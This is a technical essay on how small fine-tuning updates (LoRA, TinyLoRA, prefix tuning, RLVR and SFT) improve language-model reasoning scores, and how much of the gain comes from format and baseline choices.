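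Random slices are hard to optimize in models of this size, so Prasad and colleagues used LoRA instead. They tried up to 30 adapter sizes for the 4B model and 20 for the 1B, from rank 1 on two attention matrices per layer to full rank on every matrix. They defined a style's intrinsic dimension as the parameter count of the smallest adapter that passed a fixed accuracy on the training problems (63.0% for the 4B model and 24.3% for the 1B). Even the smallest adapter has hundreds of thousands of trainable parameters, so the measured dimensions can be compared between styles but not with TinyLoRA's 13 parameters.

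| Style of the training solutions (Gemma-3 4B) | Trained parameters needed (millions) | GSM8K test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 14.9 |
| Terse equations | 533 | 44.6 |
| Short explanation | 3.9 | 59.0 |
| Short explanation plus 2 irrelevant steps | 533 | 50.1 |
| Short explanation plus 8 irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 23.0 |
| Unrestricted explanation | 2.1 | 67.5 |
| Program, run by an interpreter | 1.5 | 62.8 |

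The first figure exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank adapter contains two large matrices for each one it modifies. At that size, the answer-only model could exceed 63% accuracy on its training problems but solved only 15% of the test problems. It had evidently memorized many answers, which takes many parameters here, as it did with the shuffled digits. Wrong solutions also raise the number of parameters needed, which rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion when half of the short explanations led to a wrong answer.

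A written explanation gives the model more text to learn but makes the task simpler, because it replaces one difficult step from question to answer with several small ones that the model can almost do already. Extra length doesn't help by itself, since adding filler text to the bare answers raised test accuracy only to 16.5%.

The ranking of the 14 styles by intrinsic dimension closely matched their ranking by accuracy on GSM8K and five altered versions of it, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 for the 4B model and 0.75 for the 1B model. The probability that the base model already assigned to the solution tokens predicted accuracy nearly as well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.63. This supports the view that fine-tuning works best on reasoning close to what the model would write anyway, though most of the solutions came from a larger model of the same family.

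The interpreter does the arithmetic for the programs, but this does not fully explain why they needed the fewest parameters. The 4B model needed only 1.5 million parameters even when it had to work out the program's result itself. The 1B model needed 1.0 million with the interpreter and 7.3 million without it.

Including intermediate steps in the training text does not always help. On a group of puzzles that included rotating coloured cubes and counting rectangles, the 4B model needed the fewest parameters and scored best when it learned to give only the answer. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports that rank-1 adapters came close to a perfect score on two other spatial tasks, but only if the training text included the intermediate steps.

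### A rank-1 update as a detector and a push

With a for the single row of A and b for the single column of B, the effect of a rank-1 adapter on an input x is

ΔWx = b(a·x)

The dot product a·x, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how strongly x matches a, and b is the direction of the resulting change. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) calls a the "read vector" and b the "write vector".

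Suppose the input has three entries and the output has two, which are the scores for writing "+" and "×" next. Let a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = (0.1, −0.1).

- For x = (3, 4, 7), the detector reads 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5, and the adapter adds (0.5, −0.5) to the scores.
- For x = (4, −3, 7), it reads 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, and the scores stay as they were.
- For x = (−3, −4, 7), it reads −5, and the push reverses to (−0.5, 0.5).

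Suppose that the frozen matrix gives the first input scores of 1.0 for "+" and 1.4 for "×", so the model writes "+" with a probability of 40%. The push changes the scores to 1.5 and 0.9, which raises the probability to 65% and makes "+" the greedy choice. If the original scores had been 1.0 and 5.0, the same push would have raised the probability of "+" only from 1.8% to 4.7%. A small push therefore has the most effect when the two scores are close. In a real model, b usually feeds into later layers, which can amplify the push or cancel it.

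Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, studied what such detectors respond to in practice. They trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter raised accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0% on MATH-500 and from 23% to 50% on AIME24. Full fine-tuning reached 92.2% on MATH-500 and 60% on AIME24. The adapter covered 448 matrices, so it produced 448 detector readings for every token.

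One detector responded to the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, and another to single-letter variables. Using a language model as a judge, Ward and colleagues found one clear meaning for 22% of the detectors, roughly the same rate as for ordinary MLP neurons. The pushes are harder to interpret. When they added individual push directions to the model's activations, they often needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack constantly. The gain may depend on many small pushes acting together.

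In these experiments the adapter forced the change to be rank 1. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) covers eight models in which training could change every weight. After reinforcement learning, the rank-1 part of the change reproduced nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. More directions were needed to reproduce the gains from supervised fine-tuning and from training on another model's outputs. This fits Thinking Machines' finding that reinforcement learning requires very little adapter capacity.

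### Small improvements over many steps

A small improvement at each step can produce a large one over a whole solution. For example, if a problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is p²⁰. An adapter that raised p from 0.97 to 0.99, fixing two steps in every hundred, would raise that chance from 54% to 82%.

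*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the success rate drops to s, which is ln s / ln p. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 23 steps at p = 0.97 and 69 steps at p = 0.99.

GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so errors compound less. The same two-point improvement in per-step accuracy would raise accuracy from 78% to 92% on an eight-step problem, from 94% to 98% on a two-step problem, and by only two points on a bare sum answered in one step. This is another reason a large gain on word problems need not mean much better arithmetic.

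Real models break the independence assumption. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Most made almost no mistakes on the first step, but even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. Planting errors in earlier turns made later errors more likely, except in models trained to reason at length before answering.

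*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger departure from the formula. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single GSM8K problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of chained pairs, in which the second problem uses the answer to the first, but it solved 35.1%. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised that only to 39.4%, while training on single problems and then chained pairs raised it to 56.2%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that long problems require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

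The multiplication can therefore overestimate the gain from making single steps more accurate. It can also underestimate that gain, because preventing an early mistake may prevent later ones it would have caused. The formula treats all causes of failure alike, so the two failed steps in a hundred could be calculation errors, misread quantities or places where the model stopped writing too soon.

### Whether a prompt could replace the adapter

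If a prompt could do everything an adapter does, the adapter would only be a convenient way to give instructions. Whether a prompt can do this depends on the kind of prompt. In an attention layer, each token has a key, which determines how strongly other tokens attend to it, and a value, which is what they receive from it. The output for a token is an average of the values, weighted by how strongly the token attends to each one.

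A written prompt adds tokens, and the frozen model computes their keys and values. Prompt tuning replaces the words with trained input vectors that need not correspond to any word. Prefix tuning directly trains extra keys and values at every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks written prompts as the least expressive of the three methods and trained prefixes as the most expressive.

Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCACHE*, compared prefix tuning with LoRA mathematically. Their theorem covers a single attention layer and a fixed input. It counts how many new directions each method can add to the values, meaning directions that the frozen model does not already produce for that input:

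LoRA on the value matrix: min(t, r, ν)

Prefix tuning: min(m, ν)

Here r is the adapter's rank, m is the number of prefix vectors, t is the number of independent directions among the input's token vectors, and ν is the number of directions still unused. The method with the higher count can produce every set of new directions that the other can, plus additional sets.

The number of new directions LoRA can add depends on t because the adapter can only transform the input's vectors. For an input with t = 60 and plenty of unused directions, a rank-8 adapter can add 8 new directions and a rank-128 adapter can add 60, while a prefix of 16 vectors can add 16. LoRA adds none if it modifies only the query and key matrices, because these control the attention weights and can only change how the existing values are averaged.

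The theorem compares only sets of directions, not everything the two methods can compute. It leaves out the MLP layers, where Thinking Machines found that LoRA has most of its effect. The prefix values are also the same for every question, whereas LoRA's additions change with the tokens. Only the attention given to the prefix values varies.

Other results show limits on trained prompts. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a two-example dataset that no trained prompt of any length can fit, although training the MLP weights can. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a model was pretrained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. Trained prefixes could not adapt it optimally to flips from only two kinds of coin. The exact limits of prefixes remain in dispute. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes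 can substantially change how a model distributes its attention, contradicting an earlier view that they have no effect on it.

Gupta and colleagues found that, with a LLaMA-2 model on GSM8K, a trained prefix beat the best prompt of worked examples by 44.8 points. It also reached 50% accuracy with 46% fewer trained parameters than LoRA, but LoRA was at a disadvantage in that comparison because its adapters covered only the key and value matrices. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prefix scored higher than LoRA and full supervised fine-tuning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but none of the methods improved the model's results on AIME competition problems.

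A trained prefix can replace an adapter on some tasks but may not on others. A written prompt can do less, because there may be no text that produces the keys and values the task needs. An adapter that outperforms every written prompt may therefore still be using an ability the model already had. A trained prefix's success doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because training the prefix could have taught it. In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, a single prefix position contains 262,144 trained numbers, which is enough to teach the model something new.

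### Old computations and compact new ones

A low intrinsic dimension is good evidence that a model has not memorized thousands of separate answers. It is much weaker evidence that the model already had the ability, because Li and colleagues found low dimensions in networks that started from random weights, with no earlier training to draw on. One such network learned to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a moving cart, with only four trained numbers.

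One way a small update could improve a pretrained model's accuracy is by selecting a computation the model can already perform. Suppose a problem says Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, then asks for the total. Suppose also that the base model can carry out the whole solution but usually stops after finding the 24 clips for May. A rank-1 update could detect that point and push the model to continue.

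Now suppose that the model can halve 48 and can add two numbers, but the result of halving, 24, never reaches the components that add. A rank-1 update could read the direction that carries the 24 and write it into a direction those components read from. The model could then combine two calculations it could already do into one it could not do before. If both updates modify the same matrix, they train the same number of parameters.

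## How much information a small update carries

Morris and colleagues stored each of their adapter's 13 trained parameters as a 16-bit number, for a total of 208 bits. That is enough for 26 characters of text, about the length of "48 / 2 = 24; 48 + 24 = 72". This is too short to spell out a method, but 208 bits can distinguish about 4 × 10⁶² settings of the adapter. If the model already has a method, training only has to find a setting that makes the model use it.

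### Bits that need the right base model

The 208 bits are enough to reconstruct the fine-tuned model only if the recipient already has TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices and the frozen weights, which take up about 15 gigabytes for a model of this size.

The amount of information an update must carry therefore depends on the base model. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained LoRA adapters on seven base models, compressed each adapter after training, and recorded the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in held-out loss. For the same mathematics data, the file needed 0.41 bits per adapter parameter with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ranking of the datasets also varied by base model. Tagging items in financial reports took the fewest bits on six of the seven, but mathematics took fewer on Qwen2.5-7B.

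The model with extra mathematical pretraining needed more bits per number, so these figures don't simply measure what a model lacked. This may be because each file had to preserve 90% of its model's gain, and the gains may have been of different kinds.

A trained parameter also rarely carries 16 useful bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Specifying each token among 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. LoRA adapters on a model of 2.2 million parameters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. At those rates, 13 parameters would store 26 to 44 bits, though the smallest LoRA adapter in the study had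 about 12,000 parameters.

Once Tan and colleagues let training adjust the overall scale of the outputs, adapters on a frozen network with random weights stored slightly more information than adapters on a pretrained one, so pretraining did not increase how much an adapter could store. Pretraining helps a tiny adapter by providing useful capabilities that its few bits can select.

### Excess description length

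A count of stored information includes random tokens, which don't help with any other problem. Donoway and colleagues designed a measure, excess description length (EDL), to count only the information that improves predictions on new examples.

A model that predicts answers better can also compress them into fewer bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, the answer takes −log₂ p bits to send to someone who has the same model. An answer with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit.

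Suppose Alice has a set of questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have a copy of the base model. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice uses the updated predictions to encode the next one. The answers become cheaper to send as the model improves. EDL is the total cost of the answers minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the final model:

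EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on held-out examples.

Take five examples with invented losses of 6, 3, 1.5, 1 and 1 bits, and a final test loss of 0.9 bits:

- Cost of the training answers: 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 12.5 bits
- Cost of five new answers: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits
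- EDL: 12.5 − 4.5 = 8 bits

Five more examples at 0.9 bits each would raise the first total to 17 bits and the second to 9, so the EDL would stay at 8 bits. The EDL per example would fall from 1.6 bits to 0.8. Donoway and colleagues expect this steady decline when training elicits an ability, because the first few examples supply nearly everything the model needs.

They expect a different pattern from teaching, with EDL per example rising as training examples are added. A model that lacks the ability might have a loss of 6 bits on each of the first five answers and finish with a test loss of 5.8, for an EDL of 30 − (5 × 5.8) = 1 bit, or 0.2 bits per example. If its losses on the next five answers were 5.8, 5.5, 5, 4.4 and 3.7 bits and the test loss ended at 3, the EDL would be 54.4 − (10 × 3) = 24.4 bits, or about 2.4 per example. This could happen when a task has many separate parts. With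 ten equally common parts and one part per example, a model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten.

### Random labels, rival rules and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show what EDL measures, including one with random training labels. With four equally likely labels, each takes 2 bits to encode during training, and each new label still takes 2 bits afterwards, so the EDL is zero however many labels the model memorizes. The adapters that Tan and colleagues trained to memorize random tokens would also have an EDL of about zero.

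In another toy model, a learner must find out which of m rules applies. A language model might reply to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already produce all three, and a single example shows which one the task calls for. If the three were equally likely at the start, that example supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, and the model can apply the choice to every later sum. For m equally likely rules, the example supplies log₂ m bits.

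A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit on average, though a particular label can supply more. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" identifies the rule and so supplies 10 bits, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. A "no" eliminates just one rule. The same average limit applies to a reward of 1 or 0.

The third toy model separates format from ability. Suppose every training answer has the form "The answer is 24", with a different number each time. In five examples, the opening words might take 9, 1, 0, 0 and 0 bits to encode, while the number takes 5 bits every time, both in training and in the final test. The model has learned only the opening phrase, so the EDL is 10 bits if the experimenter scores the whole sentence and zero if only the number is scored. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring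 only the answer tokens, or putting the outputs into a standard form first.

Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised training, so it doesn't apply directly to the 13-parameter model, which was trained with GRPO. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons between tasks should hold the algorithm fixed. It measures how much the predictions improved but not what changed inside the model.

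### The cost of elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to several model families and sizes. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. A few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked these patterns to what the models already knew.

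In companion experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models, Donoway and colleagues looked for the point at which an adapter has too few parameters for the information in the task and starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. This happened at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation and above about 1 bit per parameter for teaching. By these figures, matching full fine-tuning would take 100 to 1,000 trained parameters for a task that elicits an ability with 10 bits, and up to about 10,000 for one that teaches an ability with 10,000 bits.

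The elicitation figure is far below the 2 bits or more per parameter that Tan and colleagues stored, so small adapters are unlikely to fall behind on such tasks for lack of storage. The adapter's few directions probably do not include the change the model needs. Kulkarni and colleagues concluded the same about TinyLoRA on Llama and Mistral.

A low bit count supports elicitation but doesn't prove it, because an update that connects two existing calculations for the first time might also take only a few bits to specify. The controls on prior knowledge reduce this uncertainty by comparing tasks where the experimenters know what the model had already learned. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison directly for a model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because its training data are not public.

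### Why rewards might need less room than worked answers

Morris and colleagues attribute the success of tiny adapters under RLVR to the amount of information in the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to learn every token of an example answer, including the phrasing and layout. If a solution has 100 tokens and the model needs an average of 0.5 bits to encode each one, the example contains 50 bits, and 7,500 such examples contain 375,000. Only some of those bits help the model reach the right answer.

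In RLVR, the model writes the text itself, so the only new information about the task comes from the reward. A reward of 1 or 0 supplies at most one bit per attempt. It supplies less when the outcome is more predictable, about 0.8 bits if the model succeeds 76% of the time and 0.14 bits if it succeeds 2% of the time.

This count alone can't explain why 13 parameters are enough. Morris and colleagues trained on about 7,500 GSM8K problems for three passes with four attempts per problem, which makes 90,000 attempts and up to 90,000 bits of reward. That is less than the invented SFT figure but still hundreds of times more than 208 bits, so most of the rewards must have repeated the same small amount of information.

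The more persuasive part of the argument is about which changes accumulate during training. Suppose the model opens some of its solutions with "Let's see", which doesn't affect whether they are correct. GRPO raises the probability of the phrase after correct attempts and lowers it after wrong ones, so over many attempts the changes cancel. If showing every calculation is more common in correct attempts, the changes that favor it add up. In SFT, every "Let's see" in the example answers makes the phrase more likely, whether or not it helps, so a small adapter would have to use some of its capacity on style.

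The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy with RLVR (%) | Accuracy with SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

With 13 parameters, RLVR gained 15 points and SFT gained 7. Increasing the count to 120 added another 4 points for RLVR and 1 for SFT. Morris and colleagues estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance as RLVR.

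However, the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the answers. The RLVR runs used the model's own attempts, while the SFT runs used the dataset's answers, which other people had written. Training on those answers is off-policy, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Imitating other people's solutions may also have made the model worse at some problems. The SFT score of 83% would be a drop from the 90.9% that Kulkarni and colleagues measured for the untrained model.

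A cleaner test would be to sample solutions from the model, keep the correct ones and run SFT on them with the same 13 parameters. Training a model on an unfiltered sample of its current outputs produces no change on average, because the sample already follows the model's own probabilities. Anything the model learned from the filtered sample would therefore come from selecting the correct solutions, as in RLVR. If SFT then matched reinforcement learning, the source of the training text would explain the original gap better than the choice between the two methods.

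### Evidence that the source of the text matters

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) comes close to that test, although its aim was to shorten solutions. It used the same SFT objective with two kinds of data. Training on solutions sampled from the current model throughout training made solutions much shorter while maintaining accuracy, whereas training on a fixed dataset shortened them only a little and reduced accuracy substantially. The study does not involve tiny adapters, but it shows that the source of the data can matter a great deal even when the loss is the same.

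The most direct evidence against a simple bit count comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained TinyLoRA adapters with 3,984 parameters on Qwen3.5-4B, using either ordinary RLVR or on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model scores every token of the small model's attempts. On mathematics, distillation reached training rewards about 10% higher on average in the same number of steps. By the bit-counting argument, distillation should suit a tiny adapter less well, because it provides far more information per attempt.

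Distillation and RLVR both train the model on text it generated, so this result fits the idea that off-policy data was the main problem with the SFT runs. It doesn't show what happens at 13 parameters, where matching a teacher's detailed scores might require more than the adapter can represent.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course project by Gernitis, also found no sign that richer feedback needs a larger adapter. The project trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with one reward per attempt, per reasoning step or per token. With one reward per attempt, a rank-1 adapter scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning scored 55.3%. With one reward per token, they scored 42.7% and 42.0%. However, the test was very unlikely to find a limit on what the adapter can learn, because a rank-1 adapter on a Qwen2.5 model of similar size has over a million parameters and each run had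 only 1,600 attempts. The scores also come from only 100 test problems.

### What SFT and GRPO store about their examples

Tan and colleagues measured the difference between SFT and GRPO in bits. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each method, using 2,000 three-digit additions. The answers were plain numbers, which leave much less room for differences of style than worked solutions do. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% with both methods.

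They then compared how well each adapter predicted its training sums and new ones. Apart from chance differences between the two sets, any extra saving on the training sums must come from information about those examples. This extra saving was about 193 bits for SFT and 57 for GRPO, or roughly 0.1 and 0.03 bits per training example. SFT stored more, as Morris and colleagues predicted, but both amounts are tiny for an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. Most of the rise in accuracy carried over to new sums.

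SFT and GRPO differed more when the training data contained facts the model couldn't guess. Tan and colleagues added questions about the secret codes of fictitious users, with answers that appeared nowhere in the prompts. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because a reward can reinforce only answers that the model produces. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of the 1,536 answers GRPO sampled matched the code.

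In the addition task, by contrast, the base model usually produced the right sum, so GRPO repeatedly rewarded the same correct answers and stored some information about them. This fits the one-bit limit, because the run had 48,000 attempts and needed only 57 bits. It also suggests that a small RLVR update can make a model more likely to give answers it can already produce, but is very unlikely to teach it an arbitrary new fact.

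David and colleagues show that an SFT adapter can contain both a useful part and a harmful part. They trained an adapter for the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B on problems with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. The model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the same adapter heavily, with no further training, raised accuracy to 82.9%, above the base model. A version cut down to one of its 16 directions and one bit per number still reached 81.4%.

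Much of the recovery came from making the update smaller, which weakened its damaging part. A very coarse code was enough to preserve the remaining gain of about five points. That gain is unlikely to come from the explanations, which didn't match the questions. It could come from the correct final answers, the way the examples laid out a solution, or a general push towards solving problems in steps.

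### From a short description to a guarantee

A short description can also show that an adapter's gain is not a lucky fit to its training problems. At most 2^C adapters can be described in C bits. The smaller C is and the more training problems there are, the less likely it is that any of these adapters would score high by chance. An adapter with a short description that scores high on many problems should therefore also do well on new problems of the same kind. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a similar argument, but their bound left a constant unspecified. Zhu and colleagues obtain percentages for models trained with RLVR.

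They first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter with RLVR to serve as the teacher, then distilled it into the TinyLoRA adapter with 3,984 parameters. Next they rounded each parameter to one of five values. For mathematics, the whole adapter then fitted in 7,726 bits, or about 1.9 bits per parameter. Their guarantee has this form:

accuracy on new problems ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m) − √(ln(3/δ) / 2m₀)

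- m is the number of training problems, 456,285 for mathematics.
- m₀ is the number of problems used to measure accuracy, 4,096.
- n is the number of answers sampled for each of those, 64.
- δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, 5%.

With C = 7,726, the first penalty is 8.6 percentage points and the second is 2.2, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 11 points below the measured accuracy. The teacher adapters took up nearly 15,000 times as much space on average. For an adapter that large, the first penalty would exceed 1,000 points, making the guarantee worthless.

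The clearest result is for turning questions into database queries. The base model got 4% right, and with the small adapter it got 64%. The guaranteed accuracy on new questions of the same kind was 56%, so luck on the training questions can't account for a gain of that size.

By the same reasoning, the penalty for the 13-parameter adapter is about 12 points, with 208 bits, 7,500 training problems, 64 answers to each and δ = 5%. If the adapter scored 91% on its training problems, the guaranteed score on new ones would be about 79%. That is slightly above the 76% baseline that Morris and colleagues used, but well below the 90.9% that Kulkarni and colleagues measured without training.

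These guarantees also assume that the base model was fixed independently of the training problems. If its pretraining data included some of them, part of the information about them would be in the frozen weights, where the formula doesn't count it. Zhu and colleagues took their mathematics problems from public collections, so Qwen3.5-4B's pretraining data may include some of them. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may likewise include GSM8K problems.

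Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training gave the base model new capabilities that generalize. The guarantee supports the claim that the gains generalize, but it doesn't show whether the capabilities are new. In the database task, a query counted only if the model put it between the required tags, so the base model may have failed some questions only because of formatting. Formatting may also have mattered in their tests across subjects, where the adapter trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general-knowledge questions 25.9 points above the base model's score. The adapter's 7,726 bits can't have held much medicine or law, but both tasks required the final answer in a box, and learning to use the box could account for much of the improvement.

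## How much of the gain comes from prompt and answer format

Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two experiments and tested the model on GSM8K. The reported score went from 76% to 91% after training on GSM8K itself, and from 88.2% to 91.8% after training on harder problems. The 13 parameters appear to add 15 points in the first experiment and less than 4 in the second, mainly because the starting scores differ.

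### Where the two starting scores come from

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the 88.2% in *SimpleRL-Zoo* on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is pretrained-only. Morris and colleagues copied the untrained scores in their six-test table from that study but labelled the row Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Perhaps they also trained the pretrained-only model and mislabelled it. If not, they compared an instruction-tuned model with an adapter to a pretrained-only model without one, and their finding that 13 parameters recover about two thirds of the full gain lacks a valid baseline.

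The two setups also differ in format, as far as the papers document it:

| | Setup with the 76% score | Setup with the 88.2% score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained-only |
| Prompt | not stated | chat template, with a request to reason step by step and box the answer |
| Decoding | not stated | greedy |
| Answer checker | exact match in training, otherwise not stated | script based on the Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code |
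| Longest answer allowed | 4,096 tokens | about 16,000 tokens |

These details don't show how much of the 12-point difference comes from format. Greedy decoding probably helped the pretrained-only model, since Kulkarni and colleagues found that its GSM8K score was 23 points lower with sampled answers. They measured 90.9% for the untrained instruction-tuned model, so the 76% may be too low. Morris and colleagues list the same score, 76.0%, for the untrained 3B model, possibly by coincidence.

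Studies can report different baseline scores for the same model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, measured 51.0% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, while Zeng and colleagues measured 63.6%. Both teams used greedy decoding and evaluation code from the developers of Qwen2.5-Math. If training raised the score to 80%, the gain would be 29 points from the first baseline and 16 from the second.

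Even the numerical precision of the stored weights can affect the score. When Wang and colleagues saved the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a higher precision, its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 39.6%. This 3.6-point increase is almost as large as the 4 points that Morris and colleagues report for training a single parameter, although the model and the test were different.

### Chat templates and pretrained-only models

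*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template, using greedy decoding and the average of 16 sampled answers. The pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with the template.

When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR, its accuracy rose steeply, but most of the increase only brought it to the score the untrained model already got with greedy decoding and no template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was already adapted to the template, gained little from the same procedure.

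The return to the no-template score shows that training removed a handicap. They read it as a sign that the model was recalling answers from memory, but the comparison alone doesn't support that, because the untrained model could have got its no-template score by recall, calculation, or both.

The opposite approach is to fit the prompt to the model. Zeng and colleagues found that asking weaker models for a boxed answer in a chat template made them write irrelevant text early in training. So for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, they used a plain prompt with only the question, the word "Answer", and "Let's think step by step."

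Researchers also tried to force the format by giving a reward of −1 to any response without a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which mostly used the box from the start, did well at first but later lost accuracy and wrote shorter solutions. Correct answers outside the box were penalized, so the reward could discourage good reasoning. Rewarding format can therefore make a model worse at mathematics, and a low score under a strict format is a poor measure of what the model can solve.

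### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues cut the training set to one problem, in which the force of the wind on a sail depends on the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. Given one measurement, the model has to find the wind speed that produces 32 pounds of force on a sail of 4 square feet. The main steps are to work out a constant, 1/256, and then the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the dataset gives the answer as 12.8.

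Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could nearly solve this problem. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 about 58% of the time and 12.8 about 6% of the time. Each training batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model made 8 attempts at each copy. Training on this one problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 72.8%, compared with 73.6% after training on 1,209 different problems.

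Training on one problem raised scores in algebra, geometry and number theory, though one problem can hardly teach a model all three. To find out how much of the gain came from format, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for any final answer that the checking program could read, right or wrong. They also put worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the six tests are MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

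| Method | MATH-500 (%) | Six-test average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no examples | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Prompt with one of the Qwen developers' examples | 34.6 | 14.2 |
| Prompt with four of the Qwen developers' examples | 49.8 | 18.0 |
| Prompt with the wind problem, solved by the model | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Training on the wind problem, format reward | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Training on the wind problem, correctness reward | 72.8 | 35.0 |

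On MATH-500, the format reward accounts for 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, or 80%, and rewarding correct answers added the other 7.4. Across all six tests, format accounts for 67% of the gain and correctness for 33%, so correctness mattered more on the harder sets. The published figures use the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, so they somewhat overstate the performance of every trained version.

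For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the solved wind problem in the prompt raised the MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem raised it to 79.2%, so the prompt alone gave 87% of the gain from training. But the prompted model scored higher than the trained one on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025.

The untrained 1.5B model did not lose points by putting correct answers in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. The untrained model scored 35.8% by this lenient standard and 36.0% by the strict one, so a better answer checker would not have raised its score.

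The model's main problem was failing to reach an answer. Only 60% of its MATH-500 responses contained a boxed answer, and about 40% showed repetition. In one case, the model copied the question and then wrote "Highlight" over and over. A format reward is given only when there is a final answer, so it trains the model to finish its responses. The model then solved some of the problems it finished.

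This also happened early. The table follows the run that rewarded correct answers:

| Training step | Responses with a box (%) | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 |
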